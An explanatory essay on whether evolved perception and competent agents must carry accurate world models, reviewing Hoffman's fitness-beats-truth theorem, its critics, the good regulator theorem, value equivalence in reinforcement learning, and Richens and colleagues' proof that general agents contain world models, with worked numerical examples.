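So far this is close to Dennett's hot-stove argument, which also denies that an inner state has to resemble what it is about. But an icon is useful only if it is reliably connected to one particular file. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* makes this point against Hoffman, arguing that if perceptions vary systematically with events in the world, as his own definition requires, they already map the world in some way.

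One of his favourite examples is an Australian beetle. Females are large, brown, shiny and dimpled, and so are some discarded beer bottles. Males mount the bottles and, as Shermer (2015) describes, keep at it until heat, hunger or ants kill them. The males clearly lack an accurate idea of what a female is, but they correctly see that the bottle is brown, shiny and dimpled. They fail to distinguish females from bottles because they had no need to until people began to litter.

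### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, compare two imaginary animals that receive the same signals from the world. Both know how probable each state of the world is, given each signal, and what each state is worth to them in fitness, meaning reproductive success. The animals differ only in how they use this knowledge. The "Truth" animal works out the most probable state behind each signal, and picks the signal whose most probable state is worth most. The "Fitness-only" animal takes an average over all the states:

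expected payoff of a signal = sum over all states of (probability of the state given the signal × payoff of the state)

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two signals. Suppose the signals are a sweet smell and a sour one.

| Food | How common it is | Chance that it smells sweet | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3 |

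If something smells sweet, the probabilities that it is food A, B or C are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, and its expected payoff is 5. If it smells sour, the probabilities are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and its expected payoff is 6.6. The Truth animal judges the sweet food to be B and the sour food to be C, and it eats the sweet one because B is worth more than C. The Fitness-only animal eats the sour one because it is more likely to be the very nutritious A.

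The two kinds of animal then compete for territories, and whichever chooses second takes the best of what is left. In a very large population, one kind drives out the other if it earns at least as much against either opponent and more against at least one. Fitness-only animals meet this condition whenever the two kinds have different favourite signals. Prakash and colleagues calculate that with n signals, across all possible payoffs and starting probabilities, the chance of this is at least:

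(n − 3) / (n − 1)

The figure is above a half when there are more than five signals, and with 101 signals it is 0.98.

The Fitness-only animal never does worse on average than the Truth animal, because it uses more of its information about the world. The Truth animal has perfectly accurate probabilities but considers only the most probable outcome. This is a familiar mistake in decision-making. People who buy fire insurance don't think their house will probably burn down, but they would choose badly if they ignored the possibility.

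The formula is also less general than it looks. Prakash and colleagues derive it by treating the two animals' favourite signals as a random pair, although both animals work from the same probabilities and payoffs. If each signal could come from only one state of the world, the two animals would always agree, however many signals there were, because the most probable state would be the only possible one. So we can't use the formula to work out how often the animals would disagree if their senses left little doubt about the state of the world.

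Hoffman's group assumes that perception estimates the probable state of an objective world only to show where that assumption leads. The assumption is standard in vision research, but the group doesn't believe it, and the abstract of the published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), states the theorem as conditional on it. The group could also say that evolution does the averaging, so that an animal inherits only the finished values, 5 for sweet and 6.6 for sour. Such an animal would choose just as well without any information about the foods. But it couldn't work out new values if food A became poisonous, just as the cook with stored values couldn't when she put on the glove.

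### One frog, two needs

The theorem compares how the two animals use the same signals. Hoffman's other argument is about which signals evolve, and *The Interface Theory of Perception* limits it to perceptions of equal complexity. A simple case gives this argument some support.

Suppose a frog has to choose between two pools, each equally likely to be any depth from 0 to 100 centimetres. Its eggs do best in 50 centimetres of water, so a pool of depth x is worth:

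payoff = 50 − (distance between x and 50)

One kind of frog has two signals, "shallow" for pools under 50 centimetres and "deep" for the others. Both kinds of pool yield 25 on average, so the signals don't help it choose. Another kind of frog has the signals "middling", for pools from 25 to 75 centimetres, and "extreme", for the others. Middling pools yield 37.5 on average and extreme ones 12.5. At least one of the two pools is middling three times out of four, so a frog that chooses a middling pool whenever it can averages 31.25.

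The second frog's signals are better for choosing where to lay eggs, even though they put a puddle and a metre of water in the same category. Hoffman's group found the same pattern in computer simulations of evolution, where perceptions that grouped things by payoff drove out those that grouped them by quantity.

Now suppose that herons sometimes attack, and that the frog then needs the deepest water it can find, so a pool's value equals its depth. The frog that sees pools as shallow or deep expects a value of 25 from a shallow pool and 75 from a deep one, whereas the frog that sees them as middling or extreme expects 50 from either kind.

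| Signals | Average payoff when laying eggs | Average payoff when escaping |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, deep | 25 | 62.5 |
| Middling, extreme | 31.25 | 50 |
| All four quarters of the range | 31.25 | 65.6 |

If the frog makes more than a third of its choices while escaping, it does better overall with the signals "shallow" and "deep". A frog with both pairs of signals could tell all four quarters of the range apart, and would do better still.

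### Many goals and one pair of eyes

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) argue in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that this situation is normal. A person may want to use a branch as firewood, a weapon or a seat. Her purposes change constantly, but the branch looks the same each time. Perception seems to be inflexible, since equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after she has measured them. One set of perceptions therefore has to serve many purposes.

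Berke and colleagues tested the argument by adapting the simulations that Hoffman's group used. Each world contained 11 amounts of a resource, and each of 1,000 agents saw every amount as either red or green. An agent's perception counted as veridical, or accurate, if the amounts it saw as red were all larger or all smaller than those it saw as green. In every generation the agents made 100 choices, each from between 2 and 11 options, and those with higher payoffs left more offspring. Offspring inherited their parent's colour for each amount, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that each colour would change. The researchers varied the number of payoff rules an agent might face, and ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number.

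With a single rule, accurate perception became the most common kind in only 8 per cent of the simulations, much as Hoffman would expect. The share rose to 12 per cent with five rules, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. Accurate perception started at a disadvantage, because about 99 per cent of the randomly chosen starting perceptions were inaccurate and most mutations produced inaccurate ones too.

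An animal doesn't need hundreds of goals for the effect to appear. The rules in these simulations were random, and many were similar. In another set, Berke and colleagues gave the agents just two rules and varied how much the rules' payoff curves overlapped. When the curves were almost identical, accurate perception won in about 10 per cent of the simulations. It won in 91 per cent when they overlapped by about half, and in all of them when the overlap was about a tenth.

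These results counter Hoffman's simulations on their own terms, but Berke and colleagues go too far when they conclude that people perceive the world as it is. With 2,000 rules, 82 per cent of the agents split the range into a lower and an upper half. They could tell only whether there was more or less of the resource, like a frog that can tell only shallow water from deep. The program also gave every agent the current payoff rule and correctly calculated which colour had the higher expected payoff. In a real animal, that knowledge of what a colour means for its current need would make up much of the inner model.

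The argument also depends on perception being inflexible, which some psychologists dispute. A frog with only two signals at a time could do as well as possible if its perception changed with its goal, so that it distinguished middling pools from extreme ones when it was about to lay eggs, and shallow pools from deep ones when a heron appeared. An animal that could perceive more features than it had goals might evolve a separate signal for each goal. Berke and colleagues accept that interface theory may be right about a dung beetle, which perhaps has only one use for its ball of dung.

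### Payoffs drawn at random

Another objection is that the theorem's payoffs can be unrelated to how the world is arranged. Prakash and colleagues allow them to be "pretty much arbitrary", with sudden jumps from one state of the world to the next. If payoffs don't depend on the arrangement, information about it is unsurprisingly useless. Berke and colleagues likewise expect no kind of perception to win in their own simulations if neighbouring amounts have unrelated payoffs, but in that case there would be no reason to perceive the amount at all.

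Hoffman's group replies that more is often not better, since an animal can die of thirst but can also drown. They also argue that very few possible payoff rules preserve the order of amounts, which requires the payoff to always rise or always fall as the amount increases. With 11 amounts and 11 different payoffs, there are 39,916,800 ways to match them up, and only two keep the order. Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, extend the argument to other kinds of structure, showing that the chance of a payoff rule preserving them approaches zero as the number of states grows.

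The counting is correct, but it applies to evolution only if every possible rule is equally likely to occur in nature. A pool 51 centimetres deep is almost as good for eggs as one 50 centimetres deep, because similar causes usually have similar effects. Physics and chemistry exclude nearly all of the 39,916,800 rules. Without the assumption that all rules are equally likely, Hoffman can still say that perceptions need not resemble the world, but he has no grounds for saying that they almost surely don't.

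The reply about thirst and drowning is better because it describes real payoffs. But it assumes that the animal only chooses among the available options. In 2015 the vision scientist Barton Anderson objected that animals also have to correct their own condition, which requires knowing in which direction it is wrong.

Suppose the frog is already in the water and can move to a spot 25 centimetres deeper or shallower before it lays its eggs. If it sees only that the depth is extreme, it doesn't know which way to go. Moving deeper would raise its average payoff from 12.5 to 37.5 if the water is very shallow, but lower it to −12.5 if the water is very deep, so on average it gains nothing. A frog that sees only "middling" or "extreme" therefore averages 25 overall, while a frog that sees "shallow" or "deep" moves the right way every time and averages 37.5. This reverses the frogs' earlier ranking,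 although they still have only one need and the payoff rule is the same.

This result is especially relevant to Popperian creatures because an animal that tests an action inwardly has to predict what the action would change. It can't predict from a signal that means only "bad" whether going deeper would help. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) similarly concludes that "fitness needs truth" in cases such as bees and bats, which need an accurate model of where things are to find their way through space.

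Prakash and colleagues also consider payoffs that change over time, and argue that the theorem still holds because both animals face the same payoffs at every moment. That is right for an animal that recalculates its expected payoffs whenever its needs change. But such an animal must keep its information about the world separate from the payoffs, so Prakash and colleagues concede most of what a defender of accurate models wants. Angelucci, Fano and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, likewise object that Hoffman's model neglects changes in the environment. Hoffman and Singh wrote in 2012 that they saw no principled reason why having several needs at once should make perception more accurate, but they left the question open until somebody had built detailed models.

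### False beliefs that help

Even if selection usually favours accurate information, some false beliefs might be useful. In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), Dennett and the psychologist Ryan McKay examined whether we ever evolved to believe something false. They set aside false beliefs caused by a breakdown in how we form beliefs, as many delusions are, and ordinary mistakes caused by poor evidence.

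They set strict conditions. The false belief must have helped our ancestors regularly, not just by luck. It must be more than a cautious way of acting, and it must help in its own right rather than be a by-product of some other useful bias.

The condition about caution excludes many popular examples. Suppose that an animal uses 1 unit of energy by running from a rustle in the grass, that it loses 100 by failing to run from a predator, and that one rustle in twenty comes from a predator. Staying put loses it 5 units on average, so it should always run, even though 19 runs out of 20 will be unnecessary. An animal that knew the true odds would run just as often, so constant running doesn't show that the animal falsely believes every rustle is a predator.

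Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, mentions a similar example by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. A prey animal sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and survives because it flees sooner. An animal that saw the distance correctly could do as well by fleeing at 30 feet, and it wouldn't misjudge the width of a ditch on the way. The blog also cites Adrienne Prettyman, who has described real cases in which human vision distorts space in ways that help us tell things apart. Similarly, a city map that enlarges the crowded centre gets distances wrong but keeps the streets in order and makes them easier to distinguish.

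McKay and Dennett considered several candidates, including self-deception and religious belief, and concluded that only positive illusions met their conditions. These are the tendencies of many people to think somewhat too well of themselves, overrate their control over events and expect too bright a future. Such people may try harder, persist longer and cope better with illness. Parents who overrate their own children may take better care of them.

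Even the evidence for positive illusions is open to doubt, because much of it is correlational. People may be optimistic because they are healthy and successful, rather than the other way round. The illusions also have to be mild. Slightly overrating his strength may help a climber finish a hard climb, but greatly overrating it could kill him.

The surviving candidates are beliefs about oneself and one's family, probably because such beliefs can affect what they describe, whereas a false belief about a stove does not change the stove. Confidence can change how hard a person tries and how others treat her, so a belief that starts out false may bring about some of the success it predicts. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) describes a similar effect in a computer model where agents evolve mistaken beliefs about their payoffs. In some environments, these mistakes lead neighbours to cooperate.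 An agent that suddenly saw its payoffs correctly could exploit its neighbours and do better for a while, but the cooperation depends on agents not doing so.

### Which differences are worth keeping

In 2026, Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, worked out the mathematics that Berke's simulations lacked. He assumes that an animal has one fixed set of signals for all its needs, and measures how much the difference between two states of the world matters to it:

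importance of a difference = average over all needs of (payoff in one state − payoff in the other)²

For a frog that only lays eggs, depths of 10 and 90 centimetres both have a payoff of 10, so the difference between them has zero importance. If the frog spends half its time escaping, when the two depths have payoffs of 10 and 90, the importance rises to 3,200. Dalla Riva proves that a set of signals lets an animal estimate all its payoffs as well as possible if and only if it never gives the same signal to two states whose difference has any importance. A new need can add to the differences an animal has to keep, but never removes one.

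On this account, Hoffman is right about differences that affect none of an animal's needs, and Berke and colleagues are right about differences that affect at least one. But Dalla Riva's proof doesn't require the signals to be arranged like the world. A frog could have four signals for the four quarters of the range, in no particular order, and estimate its payoffs just as well. So selection for telling states apart favours accurate information, but not necessarily a structural representation. The order starts to matter when the animal uses it, for example to predict which signal it will get one step deeper.

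How much information a model holds matters less than which differences it captures. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, checked every way of grouping four equally likely states for three yes-or-no tasks. In one comparison, a grouping with 1 bit of information about the world allowed perfect answers, while a grouping with 1.5 bits allowed only 75 per cent accuracy because it combined two states that needed different answers. But merely dropping a distinction never allowed better answers. In 135 comparisons between a grouping and a finer version of it, the finer one allowed better answers in 90 and equally good ones in 45.

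Those comparisons left out the energy that eyes and brains use, which also affects fitness. An animal may be better off with less accurate perception that uses less energy. If the frog spends half its time laying and half escaping, four signals earn it about 4.7 more per choice than "shallow" and "deep" do. If the energy needed for the extra signals outweighs that gain, selection will favour the simpler frog. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) also treats fitness as depending on both an animal's errors and the resources needed to avoid them. Animals that evolve more efficient ways to process information can then make finer distinctions.

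Selection can therefore leave an animal with content that is useful without being accurate, but mainly when the animal has few needs and a fixed response to each signal. An animal that tests its actions inwardly has to predict how several actions would affect whichever need it has at the time, so many more differences in the world matter to it. This supports Dennett's 1996 claim that Popperian creatures need accurate information about the world they will probably encounter. The "probably" is important because selection can't prepare an animal for differences that never affected its ancestors, such as the difference between a female and a beer bottle for male beetles.

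## How much of the world must a competent agent's model capture?

The more varied an agent's tasks are, the more of the world its model must capture. If the rewards never change, the model can leave out almost everything except how well each action turns out. But if an agent can reliably achieve many different goals that take several steps, an observer could work out from its choices how probable the events in its world are. Researchers have proved versions of both claims. Under the second claim, an agent can still miss rare events, and the proof doesn't show that the agent uses the probabilities to test its actions.

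### Models that only get the values right

A cook who has stored only two values, −8.8 for touching a lit stove and 1.4 for touching an unlit one, chooses as well as she would with a full model of the stoves, as long as the payoffs stay the same.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) made this idea exact in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, describes the world as a set of states, or possible situations. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. A model consists of the expected reward for each action in each state and the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and the action taken.

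To judge a policy, the agent needs to know how much reward it can expect from each state onwards if it follows that policy. It can start with any guess and improve it in rounds. Researchers call each round a Bellman update:

new value of a state = average, over the actions the policy might take and the states that might follow, of (reward + γ × old value of the next state)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In symbols, if the policy takes action a in state s with probability π(s, a), the expected reward is r(s, a), and p(s, a, s′) is the probability that s′ comes next:

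(Tv)(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) × ( r(s, a) + γ × Σₛ′ p(s, a, s′) × v(s′) )

Suppose a rat has found food worth 5 in the end box of a maze, and γ is 0.9. If the value of the box stays at 5, the first update assigns a value of 4.5 to the place one step before it. The second assigns 4.05 to the place before that, and the third assigns about 3.6 to a junction three steps from the box.

Two models are value equivalent if they produce the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions that assign a value to every state. An agent that uses only those policies and functions would do equally well with either model. The cook's two numbers are value equivalent to a full model because nothing follows the touch, so the update is the expected reward. They stop being equivalent when she puts on the heatproof glove, because the two numbers still give −8.8 for a lit stove.

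### How new payoffs narrow the choice of models

A slightly more complex version of the stove example shows how quickly a model's room for error can disappear. Suppose touching a lit stove leaves the cook unhurt, slightly burnt or badly burnt, outcomes worth 2, −6 and −14. She can also wear a thin glove that prevents slight burns and makes bad burns slight, which changes the three values to 2, 2 and −6.

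| Model | Unhurt | Slightly burnt | Badly burnt | Value with bare hand | Value with thin glove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −8.8 | −1.6 |
| False | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 | −8.8 | −0.8 |

With a bare hand, the two models are value equivalent, and so are many others. Only the true probabilities give the right value both with and without the glove. But the cook can choose well here without knowing them, because using a cloth is worth 1, which is better than touching under either model. Value equivalence therefore requires more of a model than choosing well does.

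Grimm and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. Adding policies or functions can only shrink the class of value-equivalent models, and the true model always stays in it. If the class has to cover every policy and every function, only the true model is left. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, 5 policies and 20 functions are enough to rule out every other model, provided they are sufficiently different from one another. Dalla Riva's result about perception follows the same pattern, since each new need can only add to the differences an animal has to register.

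Leaving things out of a model is most useful when its capacity is limited. The usual way to learn a transition function is to pick the one that makes the observed events most probable. If no available model is perfect, this method can select one that gives the wrong values even when an equally simple model would give the right ones. Grimm and colleagues compared this method with training models to get the values right, using three small tasks: moving around a grid of four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. Models trained to get the values right generally led to better policies, especially when the researchers limited the models' capacity. The researchers suggest that the same principle helps explain the success of programs such as MuZero.

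*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a later paper by Grimm and colleagues, loosened the requirement so that a model has to give only the final value of each policy correctly, not every estimate along the way. Many different models can then qualify even if the requirement covers every policy, and planning with any of them leads to a policy that is also best in the real world. If the walls of the maze change colour from day to day, and neither the food nor the rat's choices depend on the colour, a model could be completely wrong about the colours and still qualify. This freedom also depends on the rewards. If someone started putting food in the box only on days when the walls were red, the rat would need to predict the colour.

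### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim that agents must have models comes from Conant and Ashby (1970). They argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that controlling a system well requires building a model of it. They concluded that, to keep its owner alive efficiently, a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

In their set-up, a system is in some state, a regulator responds to it, and the state and the response together fix the outcome. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure the variation by its entropy:

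entropy = sum over outcomes of (probability × log₂(1/probability))

The entropy of the outcome is zero if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if it depends on a fair coin toss. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that minimizes this entropy always makes the same response to the same state.

The LessWrong post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* illustrates the proof with three equally likely states. In one of them, the regulator tosses a coin to choose between two responses that lead to different outcomes. Across all three states, the more common outcome occurs five times in six, and the entropy of the outcomes is about 0.65. If the regulator always chooses the response that leads to the common outcome, the entropy falls to zero. Choosing at random between responses with different outcomes is never optimal, because moving probability from a rarer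 outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy. The best regulators may still choose at random between responses with the same outcome, but the simplest of them don't, because this adds unnecessary complexity.

This proves much less than the title suggests. The regulator detects the state of the system and responds to it, but the proof doesn't require it to predict anything. The cook's aversion to the indicator light also meets the condition, since she reaches for the cloth every time the light is on. A regulator can even make the same response to every state, as a bolt does when it keeps a door shut in any wind. The standard of success is also odd, because a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit would meet it.

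Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some of the best regulators aren't models, but added that these are all unnecessarily complex. In his 2021 blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth says their title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, still give the theorem the strong reading, that a good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system, and they apply it to AI.

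Conant and Ashby are more convincing about the advantage of acting early. A centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Normally the skin senses cold air first, and the body responds before the blood temperature falls. A regulator that reacts only to errors, like Watt's governor, always leaves some variation, but one that responds to their cause can in principle be perfect. However, a reflex linking cold skin to heat production would be enough for this, so the cow wouldn't need a model of the weather.

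Wentworth repairs the theorem by requiring the regulator to store what it has observed in a small memory before it finds out which of many tasks it will face. It can't just store a response, because it doesn't yet know which one it will need. If the tasks are varied enough, it uses the least memory by storing how probable each state of the system is. The variety of tasks therefore makes it need something much closer to what people normally mean by a model.

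### A model for every regulator, even a doorstop

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim that every good regulator has a model by changing what counts as having one. Its theorem also covers agents that can't observe everything around them. The paper defines an agent as a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable combined states of the agent and its environment that the two never leave once they are in it.

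A simple thermostat meets this definition. Suppose the temperature rises one degree a minute while the heating is on and falls one degree a minute while it is off. The thermostat switches the heating off when it senses 21 degrees and on when it senses 18. Once this cycle is under way, the temperature is always 18, 19 or 20 when the heating is on, and 19, 20 or 21 when it is off.

An observer can therefore treat the "on" setting as a belief that the temperature is between 18 and 20, and the "off" setting as a belief that it is between 19 and 21. These beliefs also change sensibly, since a thermostat that senses 21 degrees with the heating on switches to "off", the setting whose range includes 21. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can attribute consistent beliefs to every good regulator in this way, and that these beliefs always imply that the regulator is meeting its goal.

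The result is so general because the model can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" is always that the door is in one of the positions where the doorstop will hold it. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer supplies the interpretation. They connect their work to Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. They don't think designers must start by building a model.

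The theorem is sound, but it can't distinguish Popperian creatures from other kinds. A thermostat can't predict what would happen if the heating stayed on for another hour, even though an observer can describe its two settings as beliefs.

### Reading probabilities from choices

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a far more demanding result, which they presented as an answer to Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. They assume that the world has a finite number of states, the agent can see the current state, and the transition probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent always takes the same action given the same goal and history. They assume nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

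A goal in their sense is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent has to meet now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as when a robot has to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely each plan is to work, so the robot's choice gives some information about those chances.

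The agent doesn't have to be perfect. A failure rate of δ means the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed with probability at least 0.72.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how likely a gas burner is to light when the agent presses the igniter. We ask it to press the igniter ten times, with the burner off again before each press, and to do one of two things:

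- wave at the start, and then have the burner light at most k times
- clap at the start, and then have the burner light more than k times

The opening gesture doesn't affect the burner and only shows which alternative the agent is pursuing. If the burner really lights with probability 0.7, the chance that it lights at most six times is 0.35, and at most seven times, 0.62. A perfect agent therefore claps when k is 6 or less and waves when k is 7 or more. We see it switch at 7, divide 7 by the ten presses, and estimate the probability as 0.7.

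An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must also switch from clapping to waving when k goes from 6 to 7, because it has to achieve at least 90 per cent of the best available chance of success. When k is 6, clapping has a 0.65 chance of success, and waving would give the agent only 54 per cent of that. When k is 7, clapping would give it only 62 per cent of the chance it gets by waving. By asking similar questions about every action, state and outcome, we can recover the whole transition function without looking inside the agent.

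### How accurate the recovered model is

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true transition probability. Each press of the igniter adds two sub-goals, one for getting into position and pressing, and one for the result. The opening gesture adds one more, so ten presses need a depth of 21.

| Depth (n) | Failure rate (δ) | True probability (P) | Largest possible error |
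|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.015 |

The third row is perhaps the most surprising. Even an agent that achieves goals with 1,001 sub-goals only a tenth as often as it could must encode fairly accurate probabilities.

In the last row, the error of 0.015 is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's choices might be the same as if the event were impossible. Suppose a burner explodes once in every hundred presses. The chance of no explosion in 50 presses is about 0.61, so an agent that must bet on whether there will be one should bet against it. An agent that didn't know the burner could explode would make the same bet. A perfect agent would change its bet only at 69 presses, which requires a depth of 139. An animal could therefore be very competent by this standard and still not know about a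 danger that could kill it.

The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other widens this gap. It excludes death, because a dead animal can't return to an earlier state. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals might have had to acquire world models because they couldn't safely make repeated attempts at a dangerous task. That is plausible, and close to Dennett's reason for thinking inner tests are useful, but their proof covers only worlds in which every mistake is reversible.

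The goals are also rather strange, because they are bets on how often something will happen in a long series of trials. The proof requires competence at only about n of them for each probability, but a rat could be excellent at finding food and avoiding cats and still be hopeless at such bets. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also work. If someone found a set that animals face in ordinary life, we would learn much more about animals from the theorem.

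### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also show that an agent can manage without these probabilities if all its goals concern the state that immediately follows its next action. It only has to know which action is most likely to bring about the state it wants. Suppose it always lights the burner with the igniter and never with a match. The igniter might work nine times in ten and the match eight, or the igniter might work twice in a hundred tries and the match once. A perfect agent would make the same choice in both cases. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can infer anything about the size of a transition probability from such an agent's choices.

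This seems to leave a lot of room for Skinnerian creatures and for animals that respond only to what is in front of them. But the result depends on goals that the agent either achieves or doesn't. Although the cook looks only one step ahead, we could learn a probability from her choices if her payoffs varied. Suppose we keep lowering what she gets for using the cloth at a lit stove. If she always chooses correctly, she will switch to her bare hand when the cloth is worth less than −8.8. Using her bare hand is worth 2 − 12p, where p is the chance that the stove is hot, so we can infer that she treats p as 0.9.

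An agent therefore needs to face enough different trade-offs, rather than make long plans, for its choices to encode probabilities. Goals with many steps are one way to provide those trade-offs. This fits the work on value equivalence, where a wider range of policies and functions ruled out more false models.

### A test in a world of 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then estimated the world's transition function from the agents' choices.

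For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 with goals up to a depth of 10, 0.034 up to a depth of 50, and 0.031 up to a depth of 600. For agents with only 500 steps, the error was still 0.155 at the greatest depth. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents rather than the procedure. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action about 100 times in each state, and over 100 tries the observed frequency of an event with a probability of 0.2 is off by about 0.03 on average.

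All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition, but the procedure still worked well. This is encouraging for its use on real agents, which are rarely competent at everything.

However, the experiment doesn't test the most interesting claim, which is that an agent would come to encode the same information even without a component built to model the world. The researchers gave each agent a learned transition function to plan with. The procedure used only the agent's choices, but the researchers already knew there was a model to find.

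### Hidden states and random choices

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The first is that the agent never acts at random. An agent that tossed a coin at the start of every either-or goal would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. Such an agent must favour the better alternative when the difference is large enough, so its choices still encode the probabilities, although the guaranteed accuracy is lower.

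The second assumption was that the agent can see which state it is in. The theorem holds even if all the states look the same. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually press the igniter as many times as it needs to. Only its first action requires any knowledge, and it could even achieve the goal without realising it.

The theorem holds because the goals refer to the true states of the world. Cifuentes points out that if they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that couldn't tell any states apart wouldn't need to know the transition probabilities. A penalty for being slow might also make the theorem false.

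Goals about true states can make sense for animals. A poisonous berry harms a bird whether or not the bird can tell it from a safe one, and natural selection depends on the harm. But a bird can store information about the poison only if it or its ancestors could acquire that information.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals. A goal such as "exactly seven successes in ten presses" can be met by 120 different orders of success and failure. In his version, the agent chooses between one run of successes and one run of failures. Suppose a perfect agent would rather bet on seven failures in a row than on a single success, but would rather bet on the single success than on eight failures in a row. The probability of success must then lie between about 0.188 and 0.204.

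### Is a recoverable model an inner model?

An agent has an inner model only if it uses its information about the world to choose its actions. Richens and colleagues establish that a competent agent has this information. They say that they haven't shown how the agent uses it, for example whether it plans, and that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

The world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, counting the impossible transitions. Testing each one with 50 tries takes about 50 either-or goals, or 100,000 goals in all. Suppose a device had a lookup table that listed the right opening gesture for each goal, and a simple routine for getting into position and repeating an action. We could then use its gestures to calculate every probability in its world to within about 0.07.

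Now suppose we ask the device to reach a certain state in as few steps as possible. The probabilities we calculated would help us find a good route, but the device has no entry for this goal and can't work one out. It therefore fails Dennett's condition that information must take effect when an inner trial uses it. Richens and colleagues describe learning a competent policy as informationally equivalent to learning a world model, but in Herbert Simon's terms the two needn't be computationally equivalent.

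An agent competent at every goal, however, could not store a separate answer for each one. In the same world, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ goals with two alternatives of three sub-goals each, which is too many for any brain or computer. The agent would have to work out its answers from something much smaller, and a transition function is the obvious candidate. This storage argument is a better reason than the theorem to expect an inner model in a very general agent, but it is less rigorous because there may be other compact ways to produce good answers.

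An experimenter could look for such a model by changing one fact. Suppose the igniter wears out, and the agent discovers this during a simple task. If the agent stores the igniter's reliability in one place and consults that record when choosing, it should change its behaviour in every task that involves the igniter, including tasks it hasn't attempted since. An agent with a table would keep making the old choices until it had corrected each entry. Outcome devaluation is similar, except that the experimenter changes a result's value instead of its likelihood.

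Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to a general agent. They are right that such an agent must learn how its world works. But in principle it could still choose by stored values, without predicting any outcome when it acts, so their theorem doesn't show that every general agent is Popperian. The theorem requires the agent to have a great deal of information about the world, but a plain list of probabilities would satisfy it. Dennett could accept the whole result, because the agent's inner states don't have to resemble the world.

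### When the world itself changes

Even a perfect transition function may not be enough if the world changes. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its surroundings must have learned a causal model, which includes information about what causes what. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in an unchanging world.

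A transition function contains some causal information, because it gives the results of each action. But when two things change at the same moment, it doesn't show whether one causes the other. Suppose when the cook turns a knob, nine times in ten the burner gets hot and the indicator light comes on, and otherwise neither happens. In one stove, the heat switches on the light. In another, the current reaches the burner through the bulb, so the burner can't heat up unless the bulb lights. Turning the knob has the same results with the same probabilities on both stoves, and the cook could pursue any goal equally well without knowing which stove she has.

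Then the bulb burns out. The second stove now stays cold, but the first still gets hot nine times in ten, even though its light is off. A cook who had learned only that an unlit stove is usually cool would put her bare hand on the first stove.

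## What do the world models learned by AI systems contain?

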